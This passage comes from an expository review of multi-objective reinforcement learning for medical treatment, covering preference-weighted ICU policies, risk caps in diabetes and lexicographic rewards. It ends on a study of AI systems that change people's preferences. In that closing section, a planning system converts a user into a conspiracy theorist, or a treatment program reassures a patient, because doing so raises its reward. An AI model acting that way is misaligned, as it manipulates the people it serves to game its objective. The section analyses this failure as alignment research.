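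Templin and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback would be more complicated than their simulated answers, and that yes-or-no preferences leave out a great deal. The simulation has a more basic limitation in that it treats disagreement as error. Each case has a correct answer, and the two groups differ because one is noisy or the other is biased. But patients and doctors can agree on every fact about a drug and still disagree about whether its benefits justify the side effects. The data contain no correct answer for that kind of disagreement, so accuracy can't determine how much each side should count.

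Choosing α therefore means choosing another trade-off weight, between people instead of outcomes. Suppose a patient's δ is 0.7, the doctor's is 0.2, and a program takes a weighted average of the two to choose between drugs A and B, where α is the weight on the patient's δ. With α = 0.5, the combined δ is 0.45 and the program recommends drug B. With α = 0.4, it is 0.40 and the program recommends drug A. PiPrO also uses the same α for all cases, so a patient who wants to leave the decision to the doctor gets the same balance as one who doesn't.

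## Intensive care policies whose weights can be set at the bedside

A designer who can't settle the trade-off weights in advance can use a preference-conditioned policy, which takes the weights as an input along with the patient's state. A doctor enters the weights, reads the recommended treatment, and can change the weights later without retraining the policy.

The schizophrenia charts also covered every value of δ, but they relied on an exact calculation that suits a trial with two or three stages and a few drugs. Programs for intensive care may use dozens of measurements and make a decision every hour, so they have to approximate.

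### From stored policies to one network

*Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan and Tadepalli, 2005) builds on the idea that a few policies may work fairly well for infinitely many sets of weights. The program stores each policy it learns with its expected total on every objective. When the weights change, it calculates each stored policy's value under the new weights and starts from the best one. In the first section's example, it would store drug A with scores of 80 and 30 and drug B with 50 and 70. If δ moves from 0.2 to 0.6, A is worth 50 and B 62, so the program switches to B. It then keeps learning, because a policy it hasn't stored might do better.

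A hospital can't let a program keep learning by trial and error. The program also can't store a separate value for each state when a state consists of dozens of measurements. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) uses a single neural network that takes the weights as an input. For each action, the network outputs one Q-value per objective. The program picks the action whose Q-values have the highest weighted sum.

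One record can be used to train the network for every set of weights, because what happened to a patient doesn't depend on what anyone wanted. For weights w, the training target is

r + γQ(s′, a*, w)

where r lists the rewards for the step, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount and a* is the action with the highest weighted value in s′ under w. Only a* and the later Q-values change with the weights. Abels and colleagues train on each step twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn at random from earlier ones, because a network trained only on the current weights can forget the others.

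A single network trained for every weighting of the objectives might perform poorly on each one. *PCHC* (2026) tested this with a humanoid robot and found that one policy that took the weights as an input did about as well as policies trained separately for fixed weights. However, the robot could practise under any weights its designers chose, while a hospital program can learn only from the treatments that doctors happened to give. *TORA* instead trains one model per objective and combines them only when a user supplies the weights.

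### A benchmark on hospital records

*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) compared three adjustable methods with three fixed ones on MIMIC-IV, the successor to the database used in many of the sepsis studies. The objectives were survival and a short stay, a proxy for lower use of hospital resources. The paper doesn't specify which treatments the policies choose or how it scores the two objectives. The scoring matters because patients who die early also have short stays, so a poorly designed reward could favour early deaths.

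Two of the adjustable methods are versions of Conservative Pareto Q-Learning (CPQL). Conservative methods lower the Q-values of treatments that are rare in the records, so that the program doesn't recommend them based on a guess. Conditioned CPQL appends the weights to the patient's measurements. Adaptive CPQL uses the weights to control a gate, a part of the network that strengthens or weakens other signals.

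The other adjustable method is a modified Decision Transformer from the PEDA (Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents) family. Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023) developed this family on simulated robots in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*. The model learns to predict the next action in a record from the recent states and actions and from the total reward that followed. Given a high target total, it predicts the action that went with such totals. No policy can achieve the highest total on every objective when the objectives compete, so Zhu and colleagues also fit a rule for which totals are realistic under each set of weights. When they supplied the weights as a separate item at each step, the weights tended not to affect the model's predictions, so they attached them to every state, action and target total instead.

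The fixed methods were a double deep Q-network (DDQN), conservative Q-learning (CQL) and imitation of the doctors, which uses no reward. The reward for DDQN and CQL gave equal weight to survival and a short stay.

### Scoring a whole range of trade-offs

Researchers often judge an adjustable policy by its hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of all results that at least one of the policy's options matches or beats, measured from a reference point. Suppose drug A scores (80, 30), drug B scores (50, 70), and the reference point is zero. A covers 80 × 30 = 2,400, B covers 50 × 70 = 3,500, and the two areas overlap by 50 × 30 = 1,500, so the hypervolume is 4,400. Adding the moderate drug C (60, 50) raises it to 4,600. Adding the dominated drug D (45, 60) doesn't change it, because B is better on both objectives.

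The reference point affects how much each option seems to contribute to the hypervolume. With the reference point at (40, 20), A and B together cover 800 and C adds 200, so C raises the hypervolume by 25% instead of 5%.

Zhu and colleagues also report sparsity, which is based on the squared gaps between neighbouring options and is better when lower. It is 2,500 for A and B alone and falls to 650 when C fills the gap.

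Neither hypervolume nor sparsity shows whether the weights lead to the right option. A faulty program that gave drug B at δ = 0.1 and drug A at δ = 0.9 would score the same on both as a correct one. Bansal and Sharma report neither measure, but they estimate each policy's weighted score at 11 settings of the weights, which does test whether setting the weights works.

### What the benchmark found

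Bansal and Sharma used two ways of estimating scores from old records. One was a weighted form of the importance sampling described for sepsis. These are its estimates for six of the settings, with the rest of the weight on a short stay:

| Weight on survival | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDA Decision Transformer | 0.909 | 0.864 | 0.560 | 0.881 | 0.912 | 0.913 |
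| Conditioned CPQL | 0.911 | 0.891 | 0.740 | 0.714 | 0.652 | 0.707 |
| Adaptive CPQL | 0.912 | 0.883 | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.738 | 0.760 |
| Imitation | 0.904 | 0.819 | 0.561 | 0.475 | 0.217 | 0.045 |
| CQL | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| DDQN | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.664 |

The other, fitted Q-evaluation, estimates a policy's Q-function from the records and averages its predictions for the start of each stay:

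| Weight on survival | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDA Decision Transformer | 0.588 | 0.643 | 0.608 | 0.575 | 0.555 | 0.529 |
| Conditioned CPQL | 0.259 | 0.238 | 0.349 | 0.323 | 0.240 | 0.352 |
| Adaptive CPQL | 0.342 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.255 | 0.381 | 0.325 |
| Imitation | 0.601 | 0.594 | 0.572 | 0.565 | 0.543 | 0.529 |
| CQL | 0.590 | 0.581 | 0.555 | 0.546 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
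| DDQN | 0.567 | 0.568 | 0.570 | 0.571 | 0.572 | 0.574 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that the PEDA Decision Transformer is more flexible than the fixed policies. It had the highest score at 5 of the 11 settings by importance sampling and at 7 by fitted Q-evaluation. But the fixed DDQN policy scored higher than PEDA by fitted Q-evaluation whenever survival had more than 70% of the weight, and PEDA led it by only 0.001 at 70%. The fixed CQL policy scored higher than PEDA at five settings by importance sampling.

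The two estimates also contradict each other. For survival alone, the policy that imitates doctors scores 0.045 on one and 0.529 on the other. It should score about as well as the doctors did, and their average can be calculated from the records without modelling. Reporting that average would have shown which estimate was further off.

Some of the importance-sampling figures look wrong. When a policy ignores the weights, its score must change linearly as weight shifts from a short stay to survival. The scores for CQL and DDQN don't change at all, so each would have to do equally well on both objectives, to three decimal places. That could happen by chance for one policy, but seeing it for both suggests a problem with the evaluation, especially as fitted Q-evaluation gives CQL 0.590 for a short stay and 0.502 for survival.

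With all the weight on survival, PEDA scores 0.03 higher than CQL under importance sampling, but the confidence interval for PEDA's score is 0.62 wide. The intervals for fitted Q-evaluation are only 0.001 to 0.003 wide, but they probably reflect differences between patients at the start of their stays and leave out errors in the estimated Q-function, which could be much larger.

When a doctor enters weights, the policy returned should be the best available for those weights. The importance-sampling results suggest that PEDA doesn't achieve this. No policy in the tables scores above 1 on either objective. If none can, the policy for equal weights, which scores 0.881 overall, must score at least 0.762 on each objective. With a weight of 0.4 on survival, that policy would be worth at least 0.857, but the policy PEDA returns for that weight is worth only 0.560. The intervals for these estimates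 are about 0.3 wide, so the difference may be noise, but fitted Q-evaluation shows something similar. By the same reasoning, the policy for a survival weight of 0.1 must score at least 0.603 for a short stay, while the policy for a survival weight of 0, which should do best on that objective, scores 0.588.

### Pain alone, or pain and survival

Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, looked at two settings more closely. They trained a separate policy for each, so a doctor who wanted a setting in between would need a third policy. Their data covered 47,144 stays in MIMIC-IV, and every hour the policies chose doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. For a stay of T hours, the reward for each hour is

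r = −w_p × (pain / maximum pain) / T − w_m × [last hour, and the patient died]

where deaths count up to 30 days after discharge. One policy had w_m = 0 and considered only pain. The other had w_m = 10w_p, so that a death cost ten times as much as a whole stay at maximum pain.

Romero-Hernández and Camara made w_m larger than w_p so that a death would always outweigh any possible relief of pain. But the program weighs the probability of death, so when w_m is 10 times w_p, preventing maximum pain throughout a stay is worth a 10-percentage-point rise in mortality. The program also discounts rewards by 1% an hour, which shrinks the penalty for a death at the end of a long stay. At the start of a ten-day stay, a death on the last day counts only about 2.4 times as much as constant maximum pain, so the acceptable rise in mortality is 42 points, which few doctors would expect from a policy said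 to put survival first.

Both policies mostly stayed close to the doctors' doses, because the training penalised them for departing from those doses. The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. For these patients, the pain-only policy moved towards more opioids and less propofol than the doctors had given, while the joint policy moved towards fewer opioids and more sustained propofol.

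Patients were more likely to die the closer their doctors' dosing was to the pain-only policy (rank correlation 0.119), and less likely to die the closer it was to the joint policy (−0.316). Agreement with either policy was associated with less reported pain, more strongly for the joint policy.

Romero-Hernández and Camara take this as evidence that ignoring later outcomes can lead to dangerous treatment, though they call the findings preliminary and observational. As with the sepsis policies, agreement with a policy may only reflect how ill the patients were. The pain-only policy's doses resembled those that doctors give to patients with more illnesses more closely than the joint policy's did, and the correlations aren't adjusted for this.

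The pain scores are uncertain too. Propofol sedates patients but does little to relieve pain. A heavily sedated patient may report less pain without feeling less, so a reward based on reports may rise even when the pain hasn't eased.

### One patient model for many rewards

A program could instead learn a model that predicts a patient's next state from the current state and treatment. Because the model leaves out the weights, the program can use it to plan a new policy for whatever weights a doctor chooses. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea for models simple enough for clinicians to inspect.

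A simple model has to get some things wrong, and the reward determines which errors matter. If doctors care only about blood pressure, a model can predict oxygen levels badly without harming the policy. Earlier "decision-focused" methods exploited this by choosing the model whose policy earned the most under one reward, so their models could fail when the reward changed. Sharma and colleagues noticed that several models often do equally well under the original reward, and they look for one that also does well under others. Their program maximises

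average of J_w(θ) over a range of weights + λ × J_w̄(θ)

where J_w(θ) is the real total reward, under weights w, of a policy planned with model θ. The original weights are w̄, and λ sets how much they count. Clinicians supply only the ends of the range, which is easier than saying how common each weight is.

Sharma and colleagues simulated chemotherapy for brain tumours. They trained the model with a weight of 0.75 on shrinking the tumour and 0.25 on avoiding side effects, then used it to produce policies for shrinkage weights from 0.5 to 1. For patients limited to four to six doses, these policies shrank tumours by about 35%, compared with 20% for the older decision-focused method. For patients who could tolerate more doses, both methods shrank tumours by about 50%.

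The model that produced the better policies was worse at predicting the drug's concentration, with a typical error of 1.70, against 0.14 for a model fitted for accuracy. The less accurate model overestimated the concentration late in treatment, which made the planner hold back doses when side effects mattered. Sharma and colleagues want clinicians to inspect such models for implausible relationships, but a clinician who corrected this model could make the policy worse.

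They also tested the method on 5,939 intensive care stays with low blood pressure. One reward covered blood pressure and kidney function, and the other covered oxygen and consciousness. They trained the model with all the weight on the first reward. Its policies scored better than the alternatives across other weightings, as estimated by importance sampling. Planning still produces a separate policy for each weighting, but this can be fast with a simple model, and it took less than a second in the chemotherapy simulation.

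### Settings with few patients behind them

An adjustable policy accepts any weights, but the records may hold little evidence about the treatments that some weights favour. Few intensive care doctors would accept a much lower chance of survival for an earlier discharge, so we should expect few records of what happens when a doctor does.

Zhu and colleagues had an easier task because each of the 1.8 million runs they simulated was labelled with the weights of the policy that produced it, whereas hospital records have no such labels. They also left out weights that no policy could satisfy, such as those that give a hopping robot credit only for running and none for jumping. *MODULI* (2024) tested its method on robot data with complete, broken-up and narrow coverage of preferences, because real records tend to be narrow and existing methods generalise poorly beyond them. Its results come from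 tasks with few measurements, so they may not carry over to intensive care.

Records of treatment given under other preferences can also bias the learned policy. Many offline methods keep the policy close to recorded treatments, as the sedation study did. If a doctor enters weights that few colleagues have used, the recommendation shifts towards what those colleagues wanted. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that removing records inconsistent with the target weights improved the learned policies. However, this leaves fewer records for estimating outcomes. Suppose only 50 of 5,000 stays fit the chosen weights, and five of those patients died. The true mortality rate could then be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

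Methods that estimate Q-values depend less on matching weights. If doctors gave a treatment for reasons unrelated to the trade-off, its results are still informative, as long as the patients were comparable. At an extreme setting, these methods lack examples of similar patients who received the recommended treatment.

The benchmark's intervals don't show which settings have too little data. Most of the intervals estimated by importance sampling widen as survival gets more weight, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the policies are moving away from familiar treatments. The imitation policy recommends the same treatments at every setting, and its interval still widens from 0.005 to 0.824. Most of that widening must come from uncertainty in estimating survival.

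A more useful check would count, for each setting, how often doctors gave similar patients the recommended treatment. Sharma and colleagues apply a version of this by barring any treatment that had less than a 3% probability in the training records. Under such a rule, adjusting the weight further may not change the recommendation, because every treatment the new weight would favour is barred. The screen should show when this happens, or the doctor may think that the recommended treatment is best for the new weights.

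When the weight changes partway through a stay, the program replans on the assumption that the new weight will last, as the schizophrenia charts did. Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa (2023), in *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences*, avoid this assumption by treating the preferences as part of the state and modelling how they change. *Learning What Matters Now* (2026) describes a program that infers shifting weights as it goes, but it was tested on queues, mazes and simulated control tasks, with no patients.

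### Who sets the weight

An adjustable policy is one answer to Hayes and colleagues' objection to engineers making the trade-off, but in practice engineers still choose a good deal. Romero-Hernández and Camara picked the ratio of 10, along with the networks' technical settings, according to how well the networks fitted held-out data. Fit to held-out data doesn't measure how patients or doctors value pain relief against survival. Sharma and colleagues judged a weight of 0.25 on blood pressure and kidney function more suitable for patients in a coma.

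Bansal and Sharma would let clinicians weigh survival against hospital resources for each patient. But a bed freed by an early discharge mainly benefits other people. A doctor who raises the weight on short stays when the unit is full is rationing care, and the patient might reasonably object. A hospital could set limits on that weight in advance and record every change and the reason for it. The patient or family could set the weights that concern only the patient, such as those on pain and alertness.

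As in the schizophrenia charts, the meaning of a weight depends on how the objectives are scaled. Zhu and colleagues rescale each objective by its range in the data. If a hospital did this with survival and length of stay, and stays in its records ranged over 50 days, equal weights of 0.5 would make one day in hospital as bad as a 2-percentage-point rise in the risk of death. If a single long stay stretched the range to 100 days, one day would be only as bad as a 1-point rise, but the doctor would still see 0.5 on the screen.

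*An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* notes that choosing suitable weights takes a lot of prior knowledge, and infers them from a few demonstrations instead. Using doctors' decisions as the demonstrations would bring back the difficulties of inferring preferences from decisions. Showing the predicted outcomes at several weight settings would be simpler, as a clinic could do with the schizophrenia drugs.

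None of these three intensive care studies tested its policies with clinicians. Romero-Hernández and Camara list studies with clinicians as future work, after testing on data from other hospitals. A first study could use past cases, so it wouldn't affect anyone's care. Researchers could randomly assign doctors a starting weight on survival of 0.5 or 0.9 and let them adjust it. If the doctors' final settings stayed close to the starting values, whoever chose the default would in effect be choosing the trade-off. Before doctors move the weight, the researchers could also ask them to predict how the doses will change. If most predictions are wrong, the doctors can't be using the setting to express a preference.

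## Type 2 diabetes: a limit on harm in place of a weight

A doctor who can't say whether survival deserves a weight of 0.5 or 0.9 may still be able to say how much harm is too much. A program can then maximise one outcome while keeping that harm below the limit. Insulin treatment for type 2 diabetes suits this approach because stronger regimens lower blood sugar further but cause more hypoglycaemia, in which blood sugar falls too low. Severe episodes can lead to coma or death.

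Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed such a method, benefit-risk dynamic treatment regimens, in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*. They object to combining benefit and risk in one score because the choice of score is often subjective and the resulting rule doesn't strictly control the risk.

### A cap at each stage

If Y is the benefit at each stage, R is the risk and τ is the cap that the designer sets, the program solves

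maximise E[Y₁ + … + Y_T] subject to E[R₁] ≤ τ₁, …, E[R_T] ≤ τ_T

where each expectation is an average over all the patients who follow the regime.

Caps complicate the backward calculation. If the first-stage rule leaves many patients fragile, the average risk at the second stage rises, so fewer patients can have intensive treatment under the cap. The program therefore can't solve the last stage without knowing the earlier rules. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that risk is acute, meaning each stage's risk depends on the patient and the current treatment but not on earlier treatments. They prove that the program can then solve the last stage under its own cap, add the expected later benefit to the previous stage's benefit, and solve that stage under its cap.

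Within each stage, the choice between two treatments becomes a classification problem. If a trial assigned each treatment with probability 0.5, a patient with a benefit score of 1.5 gets a weight of 1.5/0.5 = 3. The program draws a boundary between patients who should have one treatment and those who should have the other, and adds a patient's weight to a penalty whenever the boundary assigns a different treatment from the one they had. Minimising this penalty therefore favours repeating the treatments that went well. The classifier is a support vector machine, which replaces the exact count of disagreements with an approximation that is easier to minimise. To check the cap, the program adds up the risks of patients whose treatment matches the one the boundary assigns, and partly counts those just across the boundary, so it slightly overstates the risk.

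If earlier treatments do affect later risk, that risk may exceed the cap. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the published formula makes second-stage risk depend on the first treatment. Judging by its reported results, the policy trained without caps appears to give everyone the riskier treatment at both stages. The formula would then give a second-stage risk of 5, but the paper reports 3.02, about what one would get if the first treatment were still assigned at random.

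### The diabetes trial

Liu and colleagues applied the method to DURABLE, a trial that randomly assigned patients to once-daily insulin glargine or a twice-daily insulin mix. After 24 weeks, researchers checked HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. Of the patients in the analysis, the 781 who had reached the 7% target kept their first insulin, and the other 579 were randomised again. Those on glargine moved to the twice-daily mix or to basal–bolus therapy, which combines long-acting insulin with doses at meals. Those on the twice-daily mix moved to basal–bolus therapy or a three-times-daily mix.

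The benefit was the fall in HbA1c, in percentage points, and the risk was the number of hypoglycaemic events, on a logarithmic scale because a few patients had extremely large counts. Liu and colleagues trained the rules on half of the patients, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. These are the median results:

| First-stage cap | Second-stage cap | Fall in HbA1c | First-stage risk | Second-stage risk |
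|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.713 | 1.040 | 0.347 |
| 1.005 | None | 1.620 | 0.922 | 0.347 |
| 0.948 | None | 1.605 | 0.832 | 0.347 |
| 0.893 | None | 1.598 | 0.832 | 0.347 |
| 1.005 | 0.334 | 1.547 | 0.929 | 0.311 |
| 0.948 | 0.334 | 1.520 | 0.874 | 0.311 |
| 0.893 | 0.334 | 1.471 | 0.844 | 0.311 |

Without caps, the program started everyone on the twice-daily mix and moved those who missed the target to the three-times-daily mix. With the second-stage cap, it moved them all to basal–bolus therapy instead. The median risk then fell to 0.311, well below the cap of 0.334. If the stronger three-times-daily mix adds the same risk for everyone, about 64% of these patients could have had it without breaking the cap. However, the second-stage risk typically varied by about 0.03 between repetitions, nearly as much as the difference between the two rules.

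A first-stage cap of 1.005 divided the patients more gradually. With no cap on the second stage, 50.7% of patients started on the twice-daily mix, including 62.7% of those with an HbA1c between 7% and 8% but 46.3% of those between 9% and 10%. Liu and colleagues explain that the mix would cause more hypoglycaemia in less healthy patients and note that the result fits American guidelines. However, the patients furthest from the target were the least likely to get the stronger insulin.

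### The price that a cap implies

A cap on risk implies a weight whenever it changes the recommendations, even though nobody has to choose one in this method. Suppose intensive treatment gives a benefit of 1.2 with a 0.3 chance of a harmful event, and standard treatment gives 0.8 with a 0.1 chance. If all patients are alike, a cap of 0.2 on average risk allows half of them to receive intensive treatment. Switching one more patient from standard to intensive treatment would add 0.4 to that patient's benefit and 0.2 to their chance of harm. The implied weight on risk is therefore 0.4/0.2, or 2 units of benefit per unit of probability.

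A weighted sum with the same penalty on risk, benefit − 2 × risk, gives both treatments a value of 0.6. In the earlier notation, this corresponds to δ = 0.67 on avoiding harm. A penalty of 1.9 would give everyone the intensive treatment and 2.1 would give it to nobody, so only the cap can produce an even split. The clinic still has to decide which half of the patients gets the intensive treatment, perhaps by drawing lots.

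When patients differ, the benefits and risks determine who gets the riskier treatment. Liu and colleagues build on a result for a single stage that Wang, Fu and Zeng published in 2018. If one treatment is both safer and more beneficial for a patient, the patient gets it. Otherwise, the patient gets the riskier, more beneficial treatment only if

extra benefit / extra risk > λ*

where the program chooses λ* so that the average risk exactly meets the cap. This λ* is the implied price, and it is the same for every patient.

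Under a cap on average risk, whether a patient gets intensive treatment can depend on who else is in the group. Suppose intensive treatment raises everyone's risk from 0.1 to 0.3, but adds 0.8 to the benefit for some patients and only 0.1 for others. In a clinic where half the patients would gain 0.8, a cap of 0.2 allows all of them to get intensive treatment. In a clinic where three-quarters would gain 0.8, a third of those patients must go without, although their own benefits and risks are the same as in the first clinic.

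In the diabetes results without a second-stage cap, introducing the loosest first-stage cap worsens HbA1c by 0.093 points and lowers risk by 0.118, or about 0.8 points of HbA1c per unit of risk removed. Tightening the cap to 0.948 worsens HbA1c by another 0.015 points and lowers risk by another 0.090, or about 0.2 points per unit. This ratio should rise as the cap tightens, because the best rule gives up the least worthwhile risks first. The fall probably reflects noise, so these results are a poor guide to the real tradeoff.

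### Why people may still prefer a cap

A panel of patients and doctors may find it easier to agree that at most 20 in 100 patients should have a harmful event than to agree on a weight of 2 for harm. They can compare this limit with current practice and check a year later whether the clinic stayed within it. The limit also has clear units, so if an analyst counts events per year instead of per month, it becomes 12 times as large and the recommendations stay the same. The clinic could show the panel the implied weight as well, in case the limit reduces benefit more than they expected.

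Someone still has to choose the cap. Liu and colleagues based theirs on average risks in the trial and the estimated risk without caps. *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Lei and Qu, 2026) sets the cap at 85% of the risk in the records when there is no established clinical threshold. This rule requires a 15% reduction whether past care was reckless or already cautious, so it is no less subjective than a weight.

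### Where a cap misleads

If the limit applies to each patient separately, risk below it doesn't affect the choice of treatment, and no benefit can justify risk above it. With a limit of 0.3, a program would choose a treatment with a benefit of 0.81 and a risk of 0.29 over one with a benefit of 0.80 and a risk of 0.10. It would reject a treatment with a benefit of 3 if the risk were 0.31. A small error in the estimated risk can therefore change which treatment is recommended.

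A cap on average risk can hide how the risk is divided among patients. In the example with a cap of 0.2, half the patients face a risk of 0.3 and the rest 0.1. The logarithmic scale in the diabetes analysis could hide even more of this variation. If the scale is log(1 + events), one patient with eight events and another with none have the same average on that scale as two patients with two events each.

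Lei and Qu's framework can reduce this problem by combining the cap with a penalty that rises steeply as a patient's side effects get worse. With one possible setting of the curve, a patient with half the maximum burden incurs only 18% of the maximum penalty, so two such patients add much less to the total penalty than one patient with the full burden and another with none. The framework can also maximise a low quantile of the outcome, such as the level that 75% of patients exceed, instead of the average, which protects the patients who benefit least. The cap still limits only the average risk.

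### Absolute exclusions

Zhao warns that a limit on expected harm may not be enough when a violation is rare but severe, and suggests restricting individual actions as well. A large penalty can't replace these restrictions because, as in the sedation study, the program multiplies the penalty by an estimated probability. If a patient has a 1% chance of a severe allergic reaction to a drug, a penalty of 100 points lowers the drug's expected value by only 1 point. With a penalty of 10,000 points, the program may reject useful treatments over estimated risks of 0.01%, which few data sets can measure.

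A constraint removes a drug from a patient's options before the program compares them, so the program can't choose it, however large its estimated benefit. This works only for actions. A hospital can forbid a drug for anyone with a recorded allergy, but it can't forbid an outcome such as hypoglycaemia, because every insulin regimen carries some risk of it. Hospitals should exclude only treatments that are unacceptable, because excluding one out of custom takes a choice away from patients who would accept the risk.

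### Strict priorities

As the implied weight on harm rises without limit, the rule approaches a lexicographic ordering, in which the second objective matters only when two options tie on the first, just as alphabetical order uses the second letter only when the first letters match. No single reward function can represent such an ordering of two continuous objectives, because each level of the first objective would need its own range of reward values, and the number line can't contain that many non-overlapping ranges.

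Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, treat constraints as a special case of lexicographic orderings. In their simulation of cancer treatment, the first objective is the patient's average white-cell count, with no credit for going above 5. All plans that reach 5 therefore tie on this objective, and the one with the smallest tumour ranks highest. In their equations, the count settles at 8 without treatment and at about 2.2 under continuous treatment. Because the target applies to the average, a patient could meet it despite long periods near 2.

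Exact ties are rare, so a strict ordering would almost never use the second objective. Hüyük and colleagues' method, LORI, therefore treats small differences as ties. It estimates the objectives, their order and the size of a negligible difference from choices between pairs of options. The probability of choosing the first option in a pair is

P(better on first objective) + P(tie on first objective) × P(better on second objective)

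As with practical domination, treating small differences as ties can make preferences cyclic, here with only two objectives. Suppose three treatments score (1, 9), (1.6, 7) and (2.2, 5), and differences below 1 count as ties. The first treatment beats the second and the second beats the third, both on the second objective. But the third beats the first on the first objective, where their difference of 1.2 is too large to count as a tie.

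In the cancer simulation, LORI predicted 92.4% of an expert's choices, compared with 89.1% for a method that infers a single reward. The simulated expert followed a priority ordering, which favours LORI.

Hüyük and colleagues also analysed how the United States allocated donated livers in 2019. LORI ranked a patient's need above the expected benefit from the organ, and they conclude that no benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. The model's choices are probabilistic, so this does not guarantee that the needier patient will get the liver, as they say it does. With their published estimates, if the other patient would benefit far more, the needier one gets the liver about 50% of the time at a difference of 65 days and 62% at 100 days. The ordering may also reflect procedure more than values, because under American rules livers are offered based on how sick patients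 are, and clinicians can then decline one and wait for another that would benefit their patient more.

### Patients who differ or change their minds

A cap on average risk gives hypoglycaemia the same weight for every patient, so it helps a patient who dreads hypoglycaemia no more than a fixed weight does. A clinic could instead ask each patient for the highest risk they would accept. In the earlier example, a patient with a limit of 0.25 would get standard treatment and one with a limit of 0.35 would get intensive treatment. But if most patients chose 0.35, the average risk would exceed the clinic's cap of 0.2, and the clinic would have to decide whether its cap or the patients' limits take priority.

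If patients change their limits before the last stage, the program can solve that stage again under the new cap. The first treatment is harder to correct because it was calculated for a cap that stays the same, much as the schizophrenia charts were calculated for a fixed δ. Lei and Qu's cap covers the total risk over both stages, so a program can allow more risk at one stage in return for less at the other, but a patient who becomes cautious after the first stage can't undo the risk already taken.

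## When treatment or the system itself changes what the patient wants

A patient may become cautious after insulin causes a severe episode of hypoglycaemia. If treatments can change what patients want, a program that plans several visits ahead has to predict those changes, and some of them will raise its reward.

The standard framework seems to accommodate changing preferences. The designer adds the patient's current δ to the state, alongside symptoms and weight, and writes one reward function that uses the δ recorded in the state. The next visit's δ then has to be predicted, just as weight does, and the backward calculation works as before.

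### What a preference in the state leaves open

The program needs a measured value of δ, but measuring δ may change it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its results as survival rates rather than death rates. To learn how each treatment changes δ, the program also needs records of patients' preferences before and after treatment, which few hospitals keep.

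Someone must also decide which δ to use when valuing an outcome. Suppose a patient with δ = 0.2 takes drug A from the first section, gains weight and moves to δ = 0.7. That outcome is worth 70 at the first δ and 45 at the second. A reward function that uses the current δ will value it at 45 from then on. That may be the right choice, but the designer has made it without giving a reason.

The most serious problem is that the program can now earn reward by changing δ. At δ = 0.7, switching this patient to drug B would raise the value from 45 to 64. But if the program also writes the messages that the patient reads about weight gain, and reassuring messages would lower δ to 0.1, drug A would then be worth 75. The program would earn more by persuading the patient than by changing the drug, even though the patient's symptoms and weight would be unchanged. A program that only chooses drugs could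 have the same incentive if one of the drugs made patients care less about their health.

### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a framework for describing these problems. A Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, extends the Markov decision process (MDP) with a set Θ of "cognitive states" and gives each one its own reward function, R_θ. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how a person evaluates events, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The transition probabilities,

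T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

describe how an action a changes both the outside state s and the person's θ.

Any of the reward functions can score any step, including steps when the person has a different θ. The framework can therefore represent a patient who objects now to a future in which they would be content. A reward function that scores each step only by the patient's preference at that step cannot represent that objection.

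If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the designer can use it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and the designer has to choose an objective, U, that scores a whole course of events. They prove that any DR-MDP with a chosen U can be converted into an ordinary MDP by storing the full history in the state and giving U as a single reward at the end. Putting preferences in the state is therefore always mathematically possible, but someone must first decide whose preferences count.

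In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist for as long as they continue. These are his scores for each step:

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that moment. Over two steps, showing him the theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so a system that plans three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for two sets of preferences and a permanent, predictable change from one to the other. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

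They then describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes when tired but wants once she has more energy. Her scores and transition probabilities are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would at least consider letting it nudge Diana, yet no formula that uses only those numbers can treat the two cases differently. Similarly, satisfaction scores in a psychiatric program can't be used to tell whether a treatment has lifted the depression that made a patient refuse it or has sedated the patient into agreement.

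### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | It favours changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
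| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | It can prevent people from changing their minds, or give them a life they come to dislike |
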